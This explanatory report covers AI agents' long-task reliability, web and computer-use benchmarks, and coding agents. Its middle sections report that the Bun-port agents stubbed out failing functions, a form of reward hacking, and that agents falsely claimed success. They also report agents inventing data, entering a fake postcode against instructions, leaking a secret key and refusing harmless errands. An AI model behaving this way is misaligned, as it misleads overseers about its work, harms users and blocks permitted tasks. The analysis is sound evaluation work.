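| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's prediction | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025, older task set) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

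Ord's half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, based on its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That is more than three times the measured 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that older models had managed about the same 80% horizon, so Opus 4.5 improved mainly on longer tasks. For Mythos Preview, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours 9 minutes, but the measured horizon was shorter. Both Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview fail short tasks more often than the half-life model predicts from their performance on long ones.

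### Why the gap is wider than a half-life predicts

Ord's curve fixes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at 0.32, whatever the data. METR's curve has a second adjustable number, the steepness β, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, so its ratio depends on the data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) writes the chance of success on METR's curve as 1/[1 + (t/h)^β], where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. The ratio is then 4^(−1/β). A steepness of 1.22 would give Ord's 0.32, and a steepness of 1 gives 0.25, which is close to the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Opus 4.5 figures imply a steepness of about 0.58 and therefore a smaller ratio.

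The data probably depart from a constant risk of failure because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of failure during each task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Overall, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, compared with 0.32 if all tasks had the same half-life. The ratio is lower because the hard tasks reduce the agent's average success on short work, while the easy ones keep that average from falling as quickly on long work.

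METR's runs show such differences. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each run of every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, across all of METR's data, all runs agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench showed the same pattern.

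Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within this 2-to-30-minute range. If an agent succeeds about 80% of the time across the range, a few extra failures could change its 80% horizon a lot, so the 27-minute figure deserves less trust than its precision suggests.

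### Do agents get worse as a run goes on?

Ord's model assumes that an agent is as likely to fail in the last minute of a task as in the first. Later analysts fitted other curves to METR's results and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Ord came to agree in 2026.

Zhao shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk of failure, can produce exactly the curve that these analysts saw. The hard tasks mostly fail early, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the more likely it is to be working on an easy task. The same curve could even come from tasks on which the risk rises. More data of the same kind would not help, because METR never observes one task at two different lengths.

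Comparing two short runs with one long run can help show whether the risk of failure rises during a run. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a 30-minute task as in one run of a comparable 60-minute task. If the risk rises during a run, the agent is more likely to succeed in both short runs than in the long one, and the chance of doing so matches that of a single run of less than 60 minutes. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data. In the older data set, the results for all five frontier models suggested that the risk rises, at least on average. In the newer one, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

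Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that supports the same conclusion. Requiring an agent to succeed in all four runs of a task made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, while a constant risk of failure would have made it four times shorter. But the four runs may also succeed or fail together because the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. Zhao accepts that this could explain the whole result.

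Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task and scored every step. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so it tested only whether the model could keep carrying out a simple procedure. Accuracy fell over successive turns, even in models that were almost perfect at the start. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

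The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more mistakes the model made next, an effect they call self-conditioning. This violates the p^n model's assumption that p is constant, since one mistake lowers the chance of success on every later step. Making the models larger did not remove the effect, but having them reason before each answer did.

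Current agents usually reason before they act, so self-conditioning may affect them less than it affected the simpler models of 2025. Adding numbers also differs from operating a spreadsheet program, where a mistake changes the file as well as the record of the conversation. An agent that sorts the wrong column then has to work with the badly sorted column, however carefully it reasons.

Repetitive tasks partly avoid this problem, because the work can be divided among many workers. For this reason, METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Repetitive work is common in office jobs, and *OS-Marathon* (2026) tests computer-use agents on jobs such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense system. The paper also tried showing the agent a condensed demonstration of the procedure on a few examples before it started on the full set.

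Dividing a long task into pieces that are checked separately can make an agent more likely to complete it. Suppose an agent has to enter ten receipts, each receipt takes 30 steps, and the agent gets 99% of steps right. It has about a 5% chance of entering all ten without an error, but a 74% chance of entering any one correctly. If the harness starts afresh for each receipt and something checks every entry, about seven will be right the first time and only the other three will need another attempt. This works only when the pieces are independent and a wrong entry is easy to spot. It would help less with debugging a complex program, where each repair may expose a new fault.

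### From test tasks to paid work

METR's tasks are more forgiving than much real work. Witkin's January 2026 critique, *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them extremely unrealistic and draws on METR's own list of differences: software can grade every task, agents don't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks penalize mistakes. An agent that can try again without penalty is more likely to recover from a mistake and finish. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and reports that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

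OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working alone succeed at OpenAI employees' own research tasks. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. If success followed a constant half-life, doubling the task length would square the success rate, so October's 46% would fall to 21% on the longer tasks. The actual 35% is another sign that length is only part of what makes a task hard. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

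These rates are far below what a horizon of a working week would suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that estimates based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents do in practice, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures give this some support. If the midpoint of each range is used as the task length, the half-life on both groups of tasks roughly doubled in seven months, about half as fast as METR's recent trend. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take humans, and its employees' tasks depend on knowledge that METR deliberately leaves out. But OpenAI's tasks are closer to an ordinary job, which makes them more relevant to someone deciding what to hand over to an agent.

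The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 entire projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and small games. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours. Human judges compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. At the benchmark's launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. That result is too old to describe the agents of late 2026, and the projects were also difficult for reasons besides their length. Many required video, sound or three-dimensional models, and agents often delivered poor work or left parts out.

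Agents' Last Exam, a newer benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, also gives credit for partly finished work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra's partial-credit score was 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2's and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced it. If Fable had scored 30 points above or below its average on those nine, its overall score would have changed by about two points.

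A lead of a few points on partial credit can matter much more to a client who needs every part to be right. If an assignment has twenty independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 90% to 93.5% adds 3.5 points to the partial score, but it more than doubles the chance of meeting all twenty, from 12% to 26%. OpenAI's results on a different benchmark, which covers legal work, are consistent with this. On that benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, a submission must meet every requirement to pass, and a single invented citation reduces its score to zero. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2.

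## What do agents get wrong on websites and in desktop software?

Developers design websites and desktop programs for people, who see the whole screen at once and notice when it changes, but an agent sees much less. By mid-2026 the leading agents could usually find the right button, but on longer tasks they still forgot instructions, missed new information and submitted work with mistakes.

### What an agent sees

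An agent can receive a web page in three forms. A screenshot shows the layout, colours and pictures a person would see, but leaves out movement and anything further down the page or inside a closed menu. The document object model (DOM), the browser's full description of the page's structure, includes off-screen text and many elements that visitors never see, but it is a poor guide to how the page looks. The accessibility tree, the outline that screen readers use, is shorter, but it often leaves out controls that the site's programmers failed to label.

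Each form leads to its own grounding errors. An agent working from a screenshot may misjudge the position of a small button or confuse two that look alike. With either of the other two forms, it may choose an element that has since disappeared.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on everyday errands on live websites and let them use all three forms. One errand was to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle with four possible meeting times. GPT-5.4 couldn't find stable controls for the time slots in the weekly calendar, tried about a dozen scripts to select them, and gave up. Gemini 3 Flash sent a badly formed command and got an error. Without rereading the page, it added "Inner" to the element's label and retried, about 108 times, until it ran out of time. Qwen 3.5 got around the weekly calendar with the site's ordinary buttons. It switched to the month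 view, clicked four dates and typed in the times.

Video is harder to perceive than a page, because current models view it as a series of still frames and lose the timing between them. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) found in *OSWorld 2.0* that an agent following a video tutorial may recognise every element but not reproduce how it moves. In another task, the agent had to black out every spider in a video game clip. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a video with the right number of frames, but left a spider uncovered and blacked out parts of the background.

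### How much does grounding still matter?

Grounding, or finding the right place to click, is now a minor obstacle on short tasks in common programs. According to Yutori, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified without an accessibility tree or a separate way to run code. It couldn't have scored so high if it often clicked in the wrong place.

Grounding causes more trouble on the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 label the problems in 108 runs by each of four models, including GPT-5.5 itself, and people then checked the labels. A run could have several labels.

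| Problem (share of runs, June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread or couldn't use what was on the screen | 46% | 20% | 53% | 61% |
| Lost the goal or a constraint | 54% | 48% | 42% | 82% |
| Stopped too early or wrongly declared success | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% |
| Final result was not exactly right | 84% | 85% | 90% | 95% |

The last row nearly restates that the task failed, and a labeled problem didn't necessarily decide the outcome. But comparing two of the models gives some idea of how much grounding matters. GPT-5.5 had the fewest grounding problems, partly because it worked mainly through code, files and APIs instead of the screen on 71% of tasks. It completed 14 tasks. Opus 4.7 completed 15, despite having grounding problems more than twice as often. Better grounding alone would probably leave most of these tasks unfinished.

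### Replica sites and live ones

Researchers can test web agents on real websites or on copies of them. OSWorld 2.0 includes 31 self-hosted websites, such as MailHub, which stands in for Gmail. Researchers can reset a copy before every run and inspect its records afterwards to see exactly what the agent did. A live site may change its layout, show different versions to different visitors, or block automated browsers. These problems make tests on live sites hard to repeat, but agents have to cope with them in real use.

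Results also depend on which live sites a test uses. WebVoyager, an older test, has 643 tasks on 15 live sites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge the results. Agents scored far lower on it than their developers had reported on WebVoyager. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 did better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, but many of the other newer agents did not.

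*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later tested twelve models on Online-Mind2Web. GPT-5 came first with 42.3%, using the SeeAct harness, and the full set cost $171 to run. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% in the same harness for $246. Switching it to the Browser-Use harness raised its score to 40.0% but increased the cost to $1,577, more than six times as much. These models are all more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do on live sites in late 2026, but the cost comparison is still useful.

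### Finding something and changing something

In most tests on live websites, the agent has to find information, such as the price of a flight. Booking the flight is harder to test, because a successful agent would really buy a ticket. ClawBench gets around this with 153 tasks that involve buying, booking, applying or filling in forms on 144 live platforms.

Before the test, a person completes each task, and the researchers identify the message to the website that would place the order or submit the form. When an agent's browser tries to send that message, the researchers' software records its contents and blocks it. The agent does everything before that step on the real site. A judge then decides whether the agent passed by comparing its run with the person's.

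The table shows the results, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026. A tool call here is a single browser action, such as a click.

| Model | Tasks completed | Median tool calls per run | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | $1.68 |
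| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | $0.11 |

All eight models failed the same 68 tasks, and no task was completed by all eight. GPT-5.4's score is weak evidence of whether it can operate a website, because it typically made only four tool calls and ended 85 of its 153 runs itself. It did far better on OSWorld-Verified. The researchers also saw models refuse harmless errands on safety grounds. All eight models predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which would probably do better.

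Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the runs, including its own. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of its verdicts on its own runs and 85% of those on GPT-5.4's. They would have given both models slightly higher scores, so Sonnet 4.6 doesn't seem to have inflated its own result.

For six of the eight models tested on ClawBench, a large group of failed runs reached the final confirmation page but never submitted anything. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Sonnet 4.6 put the right kinds of product in the basket and went to the checkout, but the run ended halfway through entering the street address. Its instructions authorised every step and told it not to ask for confirmation, so it wasn't waiting for permission. Outside a test, though, many users would want an agent to pause before spending their money, and an agent that did so would fail the ClawBench task.

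Persistence didn't make up for a bad approach. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls in the runs it passed and 120 in those it failed. On Airbnb, it hit the 30-minute limit after performing 1,204 actions on a page that kept changing. A person typically needed about four and a half minutes for one of these tasks.

The researchers examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures in detail. Nearly half of the problems they found were access limits, either logins or sites that block automated browsers. The agent stopped before submitting in seven runs, chose the wrong version of a product in four, and made up information in two.

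The DoorDash task shows how an agent can wrongly conclude that it has succeeded. Sonnet 4.6 had to order a Big Mac and 20 Chicken McNuggets. It put both in the cart, declared the order correct and went to the checkout. But the message its browser sent had no cart number, so no order would have gone through. The judge also objected that the agent had chosen a box of 20 McNuggets instead of two boxes of ten, but this objection looks mistaken because the instruction asked for a 20-piece.

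The judge could also be too generous. It passed a run on the Make-A-Wish site in which the agent had invented a phone number. On the American insurance site Insurify, Qwen 3.5 went through about forty screens to get car insurance quotes for a user in Toronto. When the site rejected the user's Canadian postcode, the agent entered a New York one, which the site accepted. The resulting quotes were of no use to a driver in Toronto, and the agent had been instructed to stop and explain if it lacked information that the task required. The researchers present this run as a success for persistence, but the user would have been better off if the agent had given up.

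These results don't show how much harder it is to change something on a site than to find something, because Online-Mind2Web and ClawBench also differ in their tasks, harnesses and judges. Even among tasks that change something, difficulty varies widely. Sonnet 4.6 completed 10 of the 16 shopping tasks and none of the eight involving job searches.

### Screens that change before the agent acts

If the screen changes between an agent's screenshot and its action, the agent can choose the right action and still click in the wrong place. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to book a suite in a Paris hotel on a replica travel site, but an advertisement drifts around the screen and covers the results. The agent clicks where its screenshot showed the close button, but the advertisement has already moved.

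XLANG Lab argues that extra reasoning cannot solve this problem, because the delay between looking and acting is built into this kind of agent. It might make the problem worse by lengthening the delay. An agent that watched the screen continuously would not have the same difficulty.

Some agents do get past moving screens, though. Opus 4.7 dealt with the advertisement in one run and went on to the checkout. In a browser game where a dinosaur must jump over obstacles, GPT-5.5 inserted a script into the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks with fast-changing screens, well above its average across the benchmark. But the dinosaur script does not show whether GPT-5.5 can follow movement itself, and this method would not work in a program that the agent's code cannot reach.

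### OSWorld 2.0 and the missed checkpoint

OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 workflows, such as preparing purchase orders, editing a video or applying for a visa document. The median workflow takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. About 90% of the workflows came from trained annotators who had studied the programs through tutorials and documentation. These workflows are therefore careful reconstructions of professional work, and may miss difficulties that only an experienced professional would know about.

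Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the checkpoints can carry different weights. The partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent meets. Binary completion, which Epoch AI uses for its chart, is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with 20.6% binary completion and a 54.8% partial score, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 had 13.0% binary completion and a 49.5% partial score, at about $25 per task.

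The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 shows how these two measures can differ. The user has attended a conference and given a talk, and wants to be reimbursed. The agent must follow the employer's rules, find the receipts in an email account, check them against bank records, and submit the claim with supporting documents. One receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, for a total of $2,353.99. The agent must also enter an employee number that appears only in an earlier claim.

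If the task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent's only mistake was entering $1,846.00 instead of the total, it would meet 26 checkpoints and get a partial score of 96%, but it would fail the task. Strict scoring makes sense because an accounts department would probably send the claim back. In the run the researchers describe, the agent worked for 493 steps and submitted the claim with five expense lines and three attachments. It got the location for the daily allowance wrong and left out some receipt images, so its partial score was 76%.

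Most failures in June were further from success than this one. If Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks and averaged 54.8% overall, it must have averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. Agents sometimes failed at the last step, but on a typical unfinished task they had missed more than half of the work.

Long tasks were the hardest to complete. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 failed every one of the 17 longest, which take people at least 2 hours 43 minutes. The agents also had trouble with short tasks, with an average partial score above 70% on only 11% of those that take a person under half an hour. Some of these short tasks involve moving screens or checking a picture by eye, which people do with little effort.

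A checklist also covers only what its makers thought to include. In *Computer Agent Arena* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues aim for a human-centred evaluation instead. Human judges can notice faults that a checklist misses, but their verdicts are harder to reproduce.

### Losing track of the task

XLANG Lab's researchers read the runs and concluded that the agents could usually carry out individual actions but struggled most with keeping an accurate understanding of the whole task.

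Agents sometimes lost instructions they had read at the start, such as a required file format or a rule for naming files. In the expense claim, the details of the daily allowance were lost between the policy document and the form. The researchers attribute this to agents carrying such details through hundreds of steps, often only in their own condensed reasoning. If that condensed reasoning leaves out an account code, the agent may not notice.

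New information caused similar problems. In the purchase-order task, an accountant's agent fills in a form according to rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent works, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the limit on hardware spending from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier, so a form that was right ten minutes earlier is now wrong. Opus 4.7 kept the form's structure but missed an approval that arrived late. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

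An agent may also guess when it should ask. One task is to complete an application for a student visa document. The applicant must show $18,000, but the bank certificate on file shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 stopped and asked the user, played by another language model with a limited set of facts. It then noticed that the new certificate had the same account number and date as the old one, and asked about that too. It still lost marks because of a fault in the grading. Only six of the 108 tasks test whether agents ask when they should, so the results are weak evidence of how often they do.

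Skipped checks were the most widespread of these failures. About four out of five runs ended with the agent stopping too early or claiming a success it hadn't verified. In a computer-aided design task, the agent had to build a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. The result looked convincing, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter and the partial score was 0.35. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes, and the researchers expect large gains from more self-correction. That figure alone doesn't support their expectation, since an agent that makes few mistakes also spends little time repairing them. MiniMax M3 retried and changed course more than the other models, and it had the worst results.

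Agents also overlooked damage that no checkpoint measured. One uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret access key. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, and filled the disk.

Finally, the researchers conclude that agents are weakest when they must recover or keep track of hidden state, meaning facts that the instruction doesn't provide, such as the employee number in the old claim. The researchers include tasks with many items to track, conflicting sources, or updates that arrive partway through in this category. The raw scores offer little support for their conclusion. Opus 4.7's average partial score was 49.1% on the whole benchmark, and this table shows its scores on different kinds of task.

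| What the task involves | Opus 4.7 partial score |
|---|---|
| Many items to track | 52.5% |
| Unstated information | 50.4% |
| Conflicting sources | 48.0% |
| Updates during the task | 45.1% |
| Editing images, video or other media | 44.0% |
| Visual precision | 43.9% |
| Following a tutorial | 43.2% |
| Fast-changing screens | 36.1% |

The researchers associate the first four rows with hidden state, and Opus 4.7 did better on all of them than on visual work. It also completed three of the ten tasks with updates, about twice its overall rate. The researchers rightly don't rely on these averages, because an agent can fail a task before it reaches the difficult part. They instead judged, run by run, whether the agent had reached a particular difficulty and failed because of it. That is a better way to find causes, but it depends on how the labellers interpreted each run. On this evidence,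 hidden state is one of several common causes of failure, and perception matters more than the researchers' summary suggests.

### The scores since June

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly, but the published results use different versions of the benchmark and different conditions. Most of the details in this table come from Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, as it stood in late November 2026.

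| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Tested by, and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June version |
| Claude Opus 5 (listed October) | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, conditions unclear |
| Claude Opus 5 (listed October) | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
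| Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August version |
| Simular Sai (listed November) | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (listed November) | not given | 70.5% | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon (listed November) | not given | 69.2% | Google, offline tasks only, best of three runs |

The highest binary score is one of the most doubtful. Snorkel AI, which helped to develop the benchmark, lists Opus 5 twice at its maximum reasoning setting, with scores 13 points apart and no explanation. Neither score equals a whole number of tasks out of 108. The higher one matches 43 out of 97 and the lower one 33 out of 105, so the two runs probably left out different tasks. The partial scores also support the lower result. Anthropic reported 70.6% for Opus 5, and OpenAI got 70.2% when it ran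 the model on the offline tasks. Both are much closer to the lower run's 68.31% than to the higher run's 77.67%. About 31% is therefore the safer estimate of the share of tasks Opus 5 completes.

Neither figure could be confirmed from the benchmark's official leaderboard when Yutori checked it. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), last updated on 3 September, notes that the official one had not changed since 25 June.

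Some of the rise since June may come from repairs to the benchmark. In the runs XLANG Lab labelled, 31% to 43% of each model's attempts showed signs of a mismatch between what the agent did and what the test recorded. The August version changed the tasks and the grading, and the researchers warn against comparing results across versions.

Even so, repairs are unlikely to explain the whole increase. According to Snorkel AI, Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting completed 22.32% of tasks in one run and 18.81% in another, about the same as Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. Opus 5 also gets further on tasks it doesn't finish, where its lower pair of scores implies an average of about 54%, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8. Many of the failures in June therefore came from weaknesses of particular models, which newer models have partly overcome.

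Raising the step limit was a simple fix for agents that ran out of steps, but it hardly helped once they had enough to work through a task. In June, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of tasks with a limit of 150 steps, 13% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13% at all three limits.

It is harder to tell which other failures have become less common, because the detailed labels cover only the older models. But getting a task entirely right is still much harder than getting most of it right. Even on tasks and grading that Anthropic had modified, Fable 5.1 met 77.9% of checkpoints on average but completed 41.7% of tasks. The ranking of systems also depends on the measure, since Simular Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 (73.0% to 66.9%) but completes fewer tasks.

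## Where do coding agents still fall short?

Coding agents avoid much of the trouble that browser and computer-use agents have. A program is text, so an agent can read it exactly without judging positions on a screenshot, and the text doesn't change while the agent thinks. A wrong change often produces an error message within seconds that identifies the faulty line. Many projects also have automatic tests, which run the code and compare the result with the correct one, so an agent can discover many of its own mistakes. Version control, which stores every earlier state of a project, lets it undo almost all of them, whereas a browser agent can't take back an order it has placed.

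Coding agents now do very well when tests cover everything that matters. They do worse when the code must also be easy for other people to maintain, or when nobody can specify a correct result in advance.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026 while he supervised. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing leaks and crashes in Bun.

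The agents used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and about 64 worked at once at the peak. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the answers as a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked only for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. This stage took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and nothing compiled at the end. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests, until every test passed on all six versions of Bun for different kinds of computer. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would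 have needed about a year.

The task suited agents unusually well. The old program already did what the new one was meant to do, so nobody had to decide how it should behave. Few software projects start with such a complete working model. Bun's team had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests, with more than a million individual checks, could run on the Rust version. The work also split into thousands of small pieces, each with a quick way to tell whether it was finished.

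The agents needed supervision, and Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the main run, they began undoing one another's work with version-control commands. When he asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, a shortcut close to reward hacking. Sumner dealt with such problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than fixing the code himself.

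The port passed every test, but by July Sumner had counted 19 bugs that it introduced, all since fixed. In one case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original program used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached but the tests evidently did not. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version.

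Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the port as a success. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the port was already running on millions of devices.

### When the test itself is wrong

Few benchmarks have tests as thorough as Bun's, and bad tests can make a score too low or too high. SWE-bench, where the best score rose from 2% to about 95% in under three years, has both problems.

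OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI picked tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. One flawed task is to make a diagram tool show the types of a program's variables. Its tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests check fixes for three.

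Such flaws lower scores, but training on the answers can raise them, and the tasks and their solutions are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each could reproduce the official fix for at least one task, or specific details of it, almost word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. The tests required this detail, but the task description didn't clearly specify it.

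The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. An agent that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score about 84%, so the 95% scores of June 2026 are hard to explain by skill alone. Agents may have guessed some hidden requirements from a project's conventions, but they probably also remembered some solutions.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak and could pass an incomplete repair. The other broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, mostly make correct solutions fail. A model that solved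 every task except these should therefore score about 75%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%.

That excess is less certain than it looks, because people disagree about which tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, which would put the highest fair score between 76% and 85%. Some models also appear to have copied answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' own histories.

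### Harder tests

Terminal-Bench tests agents that work through a command line. The first release of version 3.0, in mid-2026, had 74 tasks in seven fields. Agents had to produce outputs such as database files, chip designs, mathematical proofs and musical scores. Experts reviewed each task, and the organisers ran an agent that deliberately tried to cheat. The grading software runs on a separate machine, which makes tampering harder.

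GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result at release, 34.4%. The table compares other models' scores on version 3.0 and the older version 2.1.

| Model (mid-2026) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |

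Grok 4.5 scored only 4.5 points below Fable 5 on the older version of the benchmark, but Fable 5 passed almost twice as many of the harder tasks. Models with high scores on an easy benchmark can therefore still differ greatly in ability, and there can still be a lot of work that none of them can do.

In the newest result, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) scored 66.4% on version 4.0. That is almost double the score on version 3.0, but some of the difference may come from changes to the test rather than better agents, because the organisers had planned to add tasks and adjust the time limits in their next major release.

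### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code that passes its tests can still be rejected. On most shared projects, a developer proposes changes in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them into the main code. Because the maintainers have to look after the code once it is merged, they also care whether it is clear, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

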